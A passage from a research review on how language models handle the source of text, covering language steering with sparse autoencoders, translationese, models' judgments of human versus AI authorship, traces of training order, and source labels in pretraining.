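The steering figures somewhat overstate how well steering works, since Chou and colleagues tried three features and reported the best. The zeros in the meaning scores also hide how much meaning is lost under steering. Dividing each meaning score by its success rate gives roughly 0.75 for prompted outputs in the right language and 0.5 for steered ones, and prompting scores higher even in Chinese. Some of that lead may come from outputs that translate the prompt instead of continuing it. One steered Spanish continuation of a sentence about why artificial intelligence is important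 drifted into claiming that no other animal can think like a human. Still, these directions almost certainly affect the output language, since steering in a random direction would be very unlikely to produce readable Chinese.

Deng and colleagues steered models from one language to another by adding the difference between a model's mean activations in the two languages, but only at tokens where features for the starting language were active. Across nine languages and three models, the text continued in the intended language between 71.9% and 97.0% of the time. Adding the vector at every token gave a similar range, 76.4% to 95.2%. The clearer benefit of selective steering was a lower prediction penalty on other languages in 25 of the 27 combinations of language and model.

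Both studies used public sparse autoencoders that were not built for multilingual work. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) explains why autoencoders trained only on English are a poor basis for steering. The difference between Spanish and Portuguese almost never comes up in English text, so such an autoencoder may have no feature for it or may blend it into features for something else. The study compared two sets of autoencoders for each of two models, one trained on English Wikipedia and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia text in 21 languages. For Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual set gave better control of the output language and better translations and summaries. The gains for Llama 3.1 8B were smaller.

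With Llama Scope, a public set of dictionaries for the Llama model, steering had almost no effect in any layer. Languages were harder to tell apart in its features than in the model's unprocessed activations. According to the study, this was due to a combination of the English-heavy training data and the dictionaries' design. Deng and colleagues had good results with the same set, probably because they used its features only to turn steering on or off and computed the steering vector from unprocessed activations.

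The same study proposes a way to choose the layer in advance. It computes a vector for each language, measures how far the vectors share one common direction, and picks layers where the shared and distinct parts are equal. In theory, a push at an earlier or later layer either fails to single out one language or damages the text. The rule picked layers 14 and 23 of Gemma 2 9B and layers 13 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which were also among the best in practice. Chou and colleagues got their best results for Spanish and French in layers 29 to 36 of Gemma 2 9B, so the right depth seems to depend on the task and the method.

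Steering can also strengthen a model's features for the language a text is already in. In *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, Wang and Koehn (2026) strengthened three such features in Gemma 3 12B just before the model answered a multiple-choice question. Average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.8% on a test of causal reasoning in nine languages, and from 54.8% to 62.6% on recognising paraphrases. On a test of whether one sentence implies another, average accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, but accuracy in German fell by 2.5, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Questions in the first two tests have only two options, so the unsteered model did barely better than guessing. Some of the gain may come from the model giving its answer in the required form more often.

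### The marks of translation

Translationese is the set of marks that translation leaves in a text. Some appear whatever the original language is, since translations tend to be simpler and more explicit than other writing. Others, which linguists call interference, are traces of the original language. For example, the German sentence "Ich wohne hier seit drei Jahren" translates word for word as "I live here since three years", but a native English speaker would say "I have lived here for three years". French has the same construction, so this phrase narrows down the original language but doesn't identify it.

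Good translators avoid such errors, but interference also affects how often they use ordinary words. *Labelled network subgraphs reveal stylistic subtleties in written texts* (2017) reports that Koppel and Ordan could identify translated English in European Parliament proceedings with 96.7% accuracy, using only the frequencies of 300 function words (such as "the" and "of"). Classifiers can also identify a translation's original language, according to Kunz's *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026). *Comparing Feature-Engineering and Feature-Learning Approaches for Multilingual Translationese Classification* (2021) found that translation is slightly harder to detect when the two languages are similar.

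### Is the original language visible inside a model?

No published study appears to have found an internal feature for the original language of a translated text in a generative model. In the closest work on activations, *Towards Debiasing Translation Artifacts* (Dutta Chowdhury, Jalota and colleagues, 2022) tested whether linear classifiers could tell translated sentences from original ones. The classifiers used sentence representations from two multilingual models that read text but do not generate it. They were 71% to 86% accurate, compared with 64% to 72% for simple averages of word vectors. Each classifier covered a single pair of languages, so the task did not require identifying which language a sentence came from. The speakers in the original and translated texts may also have talked about different subjects, so the classifiers may have detected topic rather than translation, which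 is the usual problem with source probes.

Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues then removed the direction that the classifier had used, trained a new classifier and repeated the process until accuracy fell to 50%. Removing these directions from machine-translated training data for another task raised accuracy on original text from 63.5% to 64.9%, so the marks of translation had a small effect on a system that used these representations.

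Research on language learners comes closer to showing that a generative model knows the marks of a particular language. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, put a sentence before each English essay that named the writer's first language. They tried every candidate language ℓ in turn and added up the log probabilities of the essay's tokens:

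score(ℓ) = Σ_t log p(x_t | prefix naming ℓ, earlier tokens)

The language with the highest score is the prediction. With Llama 3.1 70B, this method picked the right language out of nine for 96.0% of essays in one collection and 92.0% in another. The team had masked names, places and non-English words, so the model could not rely on them. When the team prompted the 8B version for the language directly, it was only about half as accurate as it was with this scoring method.

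Llama's weights evidently contain information about how Turkish or Japanese speakers write English, and the model can use it when a prompt names the language. The model may not infer a writer's first language without being told, and learners make different mistakes from translators. But researchers could easily adapt the method to translations by changing the prompt's opening sentence to say that the text is translated from Turkish. Asking a model directly whether a text is a translation seems unpromising, because prompted models in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) generally recognised less than 30% of machine-translated English passages as translations.

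### What small models learn from translated text

The original language can affect a model's behaviour whether or not the model represents it. Kunz trained small models, with 125 million parameters each, on English text that another model had translated from 24 languages. Each model's training text came from only one of these languages. The training sets were 100 megabytes and, for 19 of the languages, also one gigabyte. Kunz also trained a comparison model on ordinary English web pages.

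Kunz measured perplexity on ordinary English and tested grammar with pairs of sentences, one correct and one not (such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here"). A model passes a test if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. When trained on a gigabyte of text, the comparison model had a perplexity of 15.3 on web pages, and the best model trained on translations, which used text translated from Swedish, had 21.0. The comparison model passed 75.4% of the grammar tests, compared with 74.4% for the Swedish model, 73.5% for the Tamil model and 69.0% for the Javanese model.

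At this size, models did better on grammar when the original language's syntax was more like that of English, with a correlation of 0.61. With only 100 megabytes, there was no such relationship. Perplexity depended most on how well the translating model handled the original language, but this made little difference to grammar.

Kunz also tested each model on text translated from the other languages. Perplexity tended to be lower when the two original languages had similar syntax, so translations from different languages form something like dialects of English. The correlation was weak, about −0.25 for the smaller models and −0.23 for the larger ones. The texts also differed in subject matter because they came from different websites. Those from Telugu, for example, were full of personal names. To isolate the effect of translation, researchers would need the same content in every original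 language. Each model was also trained on text from a single original language, so none had to distinguish between original languages.

### Translationese in models' own writing

Multilingual models also produce text that resembles translation even when they aren't asked to translate. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier for each of five languages to distinguish original human writing from human translations, using features such as function words, sentence length and sequences of parts of speech. On new human texts, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate in every language except Pashto, where accuracy was 87.5%. The team then had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B continue parliamentary speeches from the first sentence or, for Pashto, write the opening of an encyclopedia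 article.

The German classifier labelled 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translations. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. Some of the models' English texts were also labelled as translations, but almost none were when Valentini and colleagues used a cleaner dataset of confirmed native speakers. On that dataset, the rate for German was still 18 to 26 percentage points higher than for English.

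The resemblance is mostly in how often common words appear. In German, frequent use of "auch" (also) was the strongest sign of original writing, while "äußerst" (extremely) pointed to translation. The models mostly avoided "äußerst", but the frequency with which they used "auch" was closer to that of translators. Human readers may miss such patterns. A native speaker who judged a small sample of single sentences labeled none of Gemini's German ones as translated.

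Valentini and colleagues leave two explanations open. The models may do much of their processing in something close to English, as Schut and colleagues propose, or they may have learned translationese from translated text in their training data. Greek and Pashto showed less translationese than German and Spanish, although both have far less training text. That fits the second explanation slightly better, since there is probably less text translated from English into those languages. But Greek and Pashto also have freer word order and are less similar to English, so the comparison is not decisive. A better test would compare models whose training data contained known amounts of translated text.

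### The language in which a model learned a fact

A model that learned about the rail accident only from German text may or may not be able to answer a question about it in Spanish. Researchers could test this directly by adding invented facts to the training data in one language and asking about them in others. A wrong answer could mean either that the model stored the fact in a form tied to German or that the Spanish question failed to retrieve it from a language-neutral form.

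Experiments on single words suggest that language-neutral storage is at least possible. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. While a model was translating a word, the study replaced the word's activations with an average of those for the same concept in several languages. This made the correct translation more likely, whereas it should have become less likely if each activation tied the concept to its language. However, a fact such as the date of an accident involves more than one concept, and the link between them might still be easier to retrieve in German.

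Wang and Koehn's results suggest that retrieval can be part of the problem. Strengthening a few language features raised accuracy without changing any weights, so the model must already have had some ability that its answers did not reflect. However, their tests covered reasoning and paraphrase, not recall of facts. A model that answers differently in two languages, as happens with some political questions, could also have the same facts available in both and use the language of the question to predict what kind of answer would usually follow.

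## Can a model report where a text or a learned fact came from?

A model can hold information about a text's source and still answer poorly when asked for it, as Llama 3.1 8B did with the first languages of English learners. For a fact learned in training, the model may have no information about the source.

### Asking models who wrote a text

Laubrock made the most detailed study of the gap between what models represent and what they report, testing whether models can tell human from AI writing in German. The study covers six open-weight base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3, OLMo and Apertus families, and their post-trained versions. The first of its three corpora contains 300 chat messages, each cut to its first 25 words. Students wrote 61 of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the rest. The second contains 103 segments of newspaper articles, some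 by a local journalist and some by GPT-5.4. The third contains one human and one ChatGPT summary of each of 119 textbook chapters.

Laubrock asked each model whether a human or an AI had written a text and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = log P("AI") − log P("human")

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates two things that can be wrong with such scores. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the scores tell the two kinds of text apart:

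d′ = √2 · z(A)

Here A is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. d′ is 0 when A is 50%, about 1 when A is 76%, and about −1 when A is 24%. A negative d′ means the model tends to give human texts the higher "AI" scores.

The criterion, c, measures how far the model leans towards one answer:

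c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of AI texts that the model labels AI, and F is the share of human texts that it labels AI. A positive c means the model is biased towards answering "human". This bias raises or lowers every score together, so it cannot make d′ negative.

In pilot work on the chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 16% of the AI messages as AI, although it had written some of them itself. But its confidence ratings ranked a random AI message above a random human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. Its sensitivity was therefore fairly good, but its criterion was strongly biased towards "human".

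The six smaller models had a different problem. The table gives d′ for each corpus. The probe and answer figures are medians across models, and all the answers are to the same plain prompt.

| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on word frequencies | 1.7 | 3.1 (the maximum) | at least 3.3 |
| Linear probe on activations | 1.4 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Base models' answers | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
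| Post-trained models' answers | −0.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |

The probes did no better than simple word frequencies, but the models' answers made almost no use even of such ordinary clues. Several models ranked the texts in the wrong order. After post-training, d′ was −1.01 for Qwen3 8B on the newspaper segments and −0.81 for Gemma 3 12B on the chats. These models did not necessarily give many wrong answers. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, and the inverted order was visible only in the scores.

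Post-training lowered d′ by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). A drop of that size would take a model from chance to ranking only about 40% of pairs correctly. Laubrock compared each post-trained model with its base model on each corpus, and d′ was lower in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average drop was similar across three wordings of the prompt (0.29), but results for individual models varied a lot with the wording.

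This is partly because AI writing has no single set of distinguishing features. A probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to label the AI chat messages as human and the human ones as AI, with a d′ of about −0.5. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI authorship, but the AI chat messages used more verbs and a more varied vocabulary than the students' messages. Laubrock suggests that the models follow an outdated stereotype of AI text as formal and impersonal, though the study can't test this. Including sixteen labelled examples in the prompt improved the answers in most conditions, but the post-trained models still did worse than their base models.

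The models' answers also depend on what the prompt suggests is correct. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A judge who combined this information correctly with the evidence would raise every score by ln 16, or 2.77, when the stated share went from 20% to 80%. The base models' scores shifted by 6% to 51% of that amount, while those of five of the six post-trained models shifted by 1.3 to 3.9 times that amount. So a user who mentions suspecting that a text is AI-written may shift an assistant's answer much more than the suspicion warrants.

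### Where post-training changes the answer

For some models, the developers also released checkpoints from the intermediate stages of post-training. In these models, most of the decline came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example dialogues. Laubrock used two methods to find where in the network the decline happened.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, fine-tuning had lowered d′ in Apertus 1.5 8B from 0.43 to −0.04. When the first 8 of its 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 0.59. The opposite combination scored −0.50. In OLMo 2, the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the whole decline. If fine-tuning only changed how a model phrases its final answer, it should affect mainly the upper layers. However, some stitched models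 did better or worse than both of the models they came from, so the method shows which weights can produce the difference but not where the network computes it. On the chats, early layers from the base model removed the effect of fine-tuning, but early fine-tuned layers did not reproduce it.

Activation patching can also locate the change within the prompt. Laubrock copied activations between the base and fine-tuned checkpoints at selected token positions. At layer 16, replacing the activations at the text made almost no difference, but replacing those after the text, in the question and answer cue, transferred the full effect. At these later positions, the base model's activations raised the fine-tuned Apertus from −0.04 to 0.41, and the fine-tuned model's activations lowered the base model from 0.43 to −0.42.

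In lower layers, the text's activations carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. A probe trained on one checkpoint's activations for the text worked almost as well on the other checkpoint, but at the final position, where the answer forms, it lost much of its accuracy in the upper layers. Together, these results suggest that post-training mainly changed how the model draws on the text when processing the question, and changed the representation of the text much less.

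### What 2,000 labelled examples change

Post-training can also correct a model's answers. The base version of Apertus tended to rank false negated statements above true ones such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with a d′ of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, it ranked them perfectly. A probe could decode the truth of every statement before and after fine-tuning. Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and Apertus and found thousands of requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether an AI had written a text. Perhaps fine-tuning improves a judgment only when the data contain examples of that judgment.

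Laubrock tested this by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and, in some versions, 1,994 judgments of who wrote various German news texts. The labels on these judgments were correct, random or based on the stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI. The table shows d′, averaged over three training runs.

| Judgments added to the training data | New texts from the same news collection | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
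|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Training on correctly labelled news greatly improved the answers about newspapers and textbooks, but made the answers about chats worse than guessing. To see why, Laubrock trained a probe on the original base model to recognise AI-written news, then applied it to the chats. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Training on correct labels had apparently led the model to base its answers on a representation of news authorship it already had, which was misleading for chats.

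The study shows that a small number of labels can determine how a model reports a source. It doesn't show what caused the original decline, because fine-tuning on a sample of the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. The inverted answers may also be mainly a weakness of small models, since *Frontier models need only one text* found that the strongest current models can name a text's author. But the result on chats is a reason for caution with models of any size, because a model that reports authorship almost perfectly for one genre can be wrong more often than right for another, without any sign of this in its answers.

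### Traces of when a model learned a fact

Any trace of where a model learned a fact has to be in its weights. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) looked for a simple trace of the training stage in which a model learned about something.

In one experiment, researchers took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random string such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not use what it had learned about them in pretraining. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each. Then they asked the model a new kind of question about each string and averaged its activations within each group. In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six averages lay on a nearly straight line in the order of training.

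The horizontal axis of this view was the difference between the averages for the first and last groups, so the method tends to place those two at opposite ends. The four groups between them were also in the correct order, which the method does not determine. Two other training runs, which were not used to compute the axis, showed the same order along almost parallel lines.

Linear probes could tell the first group from the last with about 91% accuracy, even for people whose data was not used to train the probe. Accuracy was 62% for telling apart the last two groups and 52% for the first two, where guessing would give 50%. The encoding is therefore coarse and distinguishes recent stages better than earlier ones.

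A probe might succeed simply because recent material produces larger activations or more confident answers. To check, Krasheninnikov and colleagues selected training examples for the probe so that an early and a late group matched on six statistics of the activations, including their magnitude. They did the same with seven statistics of the model's output, such as how evenly it spread its probability over possible next tokens. At most token positions, probes trained on the matched examples did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples. Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, or had not trained on them at all.

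It is less clear what the direction represents. Training again on an earlier group moved that group to the recent end of the line, which suggests that the direction tracks when the model last saw a group. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it towards the recent end. After 30 further passes through all six groups mixed, probes could still distinguish the first group from the last with 63% accuracy, although the model had seen both equally recently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the direction partly reflects some form of confidence that their statistics did not capture.

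Researchers took a model trained on two groups of data in turn and fine-tuned it to answer which stage a given string came from. For strings that the fine-tuning had not covered, its answers were right 79.8% of the time. A model can therefore learn to use its encoding of the training stage in its answers, but there is no evidence that it does so without such fine-tuning.

Pretraining mixes documents from all sources together, so a record of training order would do little to separate encyclopedia text from forum text. Probes also recover the training stage much better for people than for individual training examples. When every person appeared in both of two stages, but with different questions in each, probes identified a particular question's stage only about 60% of the time, and subsequent mixed training removed this signal altogether.

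### Training a model to name its source documents

Ordinary training leaves little trace of a text's source, but developers can add markers that identify it. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides methods for tracing a model's output into those that plant markers beforehand, for example in the training data or in retrieved documents, and those that infer the source afterwards. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with markers in the training data. These markers identify single documents, unlike web-address labels, which mainly help a model tell kinds of pages apart.

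The researchers created 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combined facts about two or more of them and had an identifier made from the first three letters of their surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". The researchers trained TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents and their identifiers. They then used questions about half of the documents to teach it to answer and then give an identifier, and tested it on questions about the other half.

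The model could not cite documents from the test half if the identifier appeared only at the start or only at the end of a document. An identifier at the end failed because the model had learned to produce it after reading the whole document, whereas the test supplied a single fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence solved this problem, but it lengthened the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. A solution with smaller drawbacks kept a single identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

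With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers, which is far above chance. It gave both the right answer and the right document for only about 42% of the questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, the citation rate was 39.8%. Questions about different people with the same surname produced largely different lists of documents, which suggests that the model wasn't just matching the name in the question to the identifiers that contained surnames.

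The model also needed several versions of each document with the sentences in a different order. Copying the facts into other documents improved its answers but not its citations. Khalifa and colleagues simplified the task by limiting each fact to one document. On the real web, hundreds of pages may give a mountain's height, and a model could name a page that supports the figure even if it learned the figure elsewhere.

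*Cite Pretrain* (2025) uses a similar two-stage method, with readable document titles instead of codes. Both methods restrict the model to identifiers that exist in the training collection, which prevents invented references. The model can still cite a real document for a claim that the document does not support.

### Ranking likely documents from outside

Most models have never trained with document identifiers, but a separate system can search their training data for documents that support an answer. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested this approach with 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. They further trained nine models on the articles and variants of them, asked questions about the contents, and had different methods rank the documents by how likely each was to be the source. A method succeeded if it ranked the right article, or a paraphrase of it, in the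 top ten.

Some of the variants were decoys that shared an article's topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed to answer the questions. Li and colleagues trained their ranker to place true sources above these decoys. Its input was text embeddings, the target model's activations or both, whichever worked best for each model. The table compares the ranker's success rate with that of the best of eleven text-search methods for each model and type of question.

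| Type of question | Best text search | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Content words replaced with unrelated ones | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Placed inside a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The ranker is a clear improvement, but it fails on more than four in five indirect questions. It is also unclear how much the model's internal states contribute. Another method in the study scored each document by comparing the activations it produced with the words of the answer, then combined this score with a text search. The text search accounted for about 96% of the gain from combining them. Activations helped most when substituted words had disrupted the text search.

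A high rank shows that a document supports the answer, but the model may have learned the answer elsewhere. Every model in the study was trained on the whole collection, so the experiment could not test whether the ranker would place a document from the training data above an equally informative one from outside it. Li and colleagues present the ranker as an aid for human auditors and warn against treating a high rank as proof that a document caused the answer.

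### Did the answer come from memory or from the prompt?

An easier question about a fact's source is whether the model took it from its weights or from a document in the prompt. Early work such as *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) gave models statements that contradicted what they had learned. If the model repeated the statement, it had used the prompt, and if it gave its original answer, it had used its weights. The work then tested whether a probe could predict from the activations which source the model had used.

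Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that this design mixes up the source of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. They built examples from Wikipedia in which only one source was available. If a model could already name a person or place, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise they left it in. Linear probes that combined all the layers identified the source with an F1 of 0.94 to 0.96 in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that saw only the passage scored 0.65 to 0.67, so the wording gave some clues but not enough to explain the result.

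In these examples, though, the answer appears in the prompt whenever the prompt is the source and is missing whenever memory is the source. The probe may therefore detect whether the model is repeating a name it has just read. Tests with conflicting statements have the same problem. Detecting this repetition would still be useful, because Brink and colleagues found that errors rose by up to 70% when a model drew on the wrong source. But the hardest case in practice is a document that repeats what the model already knows.

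Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, studied documents of this kind. They ran models with and without a passage in the prompt and used the change in activations to predict whether the passage had been in the pretraining data. On Wikipedia passages, the method ranked a random training passage above a random non-training passage 71% to 95% of the time across nine models, compared with 55% to 60% for methods based on the probability of the text. The passages that counted as training data came from before March 2017 and the others from after January 2018, so the method may have relied partly on differences between older and newer articles. It failed on another collection, MIMIR. Where it works, it shows only that the model could have recalled the passage, and Yu and colleagues say it doesn't certify the source of any single answer.

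In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied how models report the source of their answers. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a simple factual question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. They kept only the runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, usually more than 90% of the total, and then investigated how the model produced the report.

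A model might report the source of its answer by rereading the document and checking whether it supports the answer. To test this, Afendulev and colleagues removed the document's stored activations, or replaced them with those of a different document, after the models had answered but before asking them about the source. None of the reports changed, although the models could quote the replacement document correctly.

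They next took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run to the other. Every report changed to match the run the activations came from. For example, the model might answer "Paris" in both runs, with a document about France in the first and a sentence about snow in the second. With the activations from the first run, the model in the second run would say it had used its document about snow. In the two smaller models, adding or subtracting a single set of directions reversed at least 98.9% of the reports, while random directions of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

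The model's report of its source depends on a trace it left while answering. Afendulev and colleagues can't tell whether the trace records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was available. When the document includes the fact that Paris is the capital of France, the model is expected to report "the document" as its source, but it may well have answered from memory.

### When to believe a model about its sources

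*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) applies two conditions from the philosophy of testimony to what models say about their own minds. Roughly, the words have to refer to the model that produces them, and the state they describe has to help cause them. The study traced the usual denial of consciousness to the example dialogues of post-training, where it was very common, though it was almost absent from the pretraining text. The models' reports also did not vary with their internal states. A model could similarly say "I learned this from Wikipedia" because assistants in its training data tend to use that phrase.

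The reports that Afendulev and colleagues studied meet the condition about causes, at least for simple questions and short documents. It is reasonable to give them some weight in those cases, though "from the document" may mean only that the document contained the answer. Nobody has shown that such reports are equally reliable with long documents and several sources.

A model's report of who wrote a text can depend on the right internal state and still be wrong. The model that Laubrock trained on news closely followed its own representation when it judged chats, but did worse than guessing. Such a report is credible only if the same model, given a similar prompt, has been accurate on labelled texts of the same genre. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, comparing its answer probabilities across many texts will reveal more than the answers will.

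Users have the least reason to believe an ordinary model when it names the website where it learned a fact. No study has found a record of this in the weights of a model trained without source labels, and the model can make a plausible guess because many well-known facts appear on Wikipedia. Its guess may still lead a user to a page that confirms the fact. To show that a model can do more than guess, researchers could train two copies on the same invented fact, placing it in a forum thread for one and in an encyclopedia article for the other. If each copy then named its own source when asked a question that hinted at neither, the difference could only have come from training.

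## What changes when training documents are labelled with their source?

In ordinary pretraining, a model has to infer a text's source from the text itself. Metadata conditioning removes that task for most of training. Developers put a label, such as a web address, in front of each document, and the model learns to predict the document with the label in view. The sum over possible sources then shrinks to a single term:

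p(next | text, label s) = p(next | text, s)

In the earlier example of an encyclopedia and a forum, the document's opening phrase raises the probability of a certain word to about 0.33. The label "encyclopedia" raises it to 0.4. A label also helps the model predict from the first word, before the text has given any clues.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, point out that without a label, whoever writes the text controls the model's estimate of its source, so a few Reddit-like sentences can tip the model into writing like Reddit. (Their own models condition on sparse autoencoder features of the upcoming text instead of source labels.)

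Labels could strengthen or weaken a model's encoding of where text came from. They might help the model learn what distinguishes one source from another, and so recognise sources better even when the labels are gone. Or the model might come to depend on the labels and get too little training in inferring the source from the words.

### Control codes

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained an early example of a model with source labels, which had 1.63 billion parameters. Every training sequence began with a control code, a label for its domain, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a Reddit forum. The model continued the same opening differently depending on the code. After the words "A knife", it wrote a horror story under the horror code and a four-star product review under the reviews code.

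For one part of the training data, the label also included the page's full web address. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses about a US president meeting a British prime minister, identical except for the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Since none of these pages existed, the model had evidently learned to use the parts of an address separately.

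Control codes can also be used in reverse, to guess where a text comes from. By Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

where x is the text, c is a code and p(c) is the probability of the code before the text is taken into account. As in Uluslu and colleagues' method for identifying a writer's first language, the model scores the text once under each code, and the code with the highest score ranks first. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same p(c), because the true training proportions favoured the largest domains too strongly. A sentence about a landlord suing over unpaid rent came out as most typical of a legal advice forum, and the opening of a Shakespeare sonnet as most typical of Project Gutenberg, a library of old books.

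The rankings were sensitive to small changes in the text. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie" changed its top-ranked source from a forum for unpopular opinions to a forum for simple explanations. Keskar and colleagues also warn that the method does not measure truth and that it often attributes contradictory statements to the same sources.

This is good evidence that the weights hold a lot of information about the style of each source. But turning that information into a guess required a separate pass for each code and a calculation outside the model. CTRL was always given a code in training, so it never had to infer the source from the text.

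### Why a marker protects useful knowledge

A label can also affect how much a model learns from the text that follows. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with biographies of invented people, each giving a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. Because the researchers had generated these facts at random, they could calculate how many bits a model must have stored to predict them as well as it did. When they trained models on these biographies alone, with each fact appearing 100 times during training, the best models stored at least one bit per parameter.

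The researchers then mixed the useful biographies with junk, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. The junk was biographies in the same style, drawn from a pool of 100 million other people. Most of these people never appeared in training, so the junk contained almost nothing that a model could usefully remember. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, but the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information. Longer training closed most of the gap. Compared with 100 exposures without junk, the models stored 3 times less after 300 exposures and 1.3 times less after 1,000.

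Adding one special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss in stored knowledge from 20-fold to twofold. With the token and 300 exposures, the models stored as much as they had after 100 exposures without junk data.

The models probably learned from training alone that the marked text was the useful part. Facts after the marker come up again, so storing them lowers the training loss later. A fact in an unmarked biography almost never recurs, so changing the weights to store it has almost no benefit and may damage something already stored. The two kinds of biography otherwise look alike, so the marker gives the model a general way to tell which names are worth remembering. The model can then learn to recall details after the marker and make generic guesses everywhere else. This explanation fits Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements of how much the models stored, but those measurements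 do not establish the mechanism.

Two other results fit. Junk that repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people did no harm, presumably because a model learns such a small set of facts quickly and then has little left to change. Labelling the junk instead of the useful text also worked, but this would be harder on the real web, where junk comes from too many sites to share one label.

"Useful" in this experiment means repeated, not accurate. Labelling a hoax site that made the same claims on every page might help a model learn from it as much as labelling an encyclopedia would. Testing whether models learn more from sources that have proved reliable would require an experiment with true and false claims.

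### Web addresses in ordinary pretraining

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested source labels on real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, their method, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), adds a line before each document with the domain name of its website, such as "en.wikipedia.org". The model is trained to predict only the document, because training it to predict the label as well slightly lowered its scores. For the last 10% of training, the cooldown, the documents appear without labels.

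The main experiment trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on the DCLM collection of web pages. The table shows average scores on ten question-answering and reasoning tasks. Each prompt contained five worked examples and no web addresses.

| Training | Tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No addresses | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| No addresses | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Addresses on every document | 160 billion | 50.3 |
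| Addresses on 90% of documents, mixed throughout | 160 billion | 56.4 |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none (MeCo) | 160 billion | 56.7 |

MeCo therefore matched ordinary training on a third less data. The cooldown matters because a model that has never trained without labels does badly when they are missing, as the low score in the third row shows.

The one-point gain was small and uneven. The score rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science and fell by 1.6 on a test of social reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once, but they found gains with models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and with two other web collections, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adding addresses did not make the model better at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity on new documents was 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the model trained without them.

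Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. The average score was again 56.7. The training benefit therefore can't depend on what the words in an address mean, and the label may only need to show which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked about as well (56.6), so the groups don't have to be websites. Producing those descriptions took about as much computation as training the model itself.

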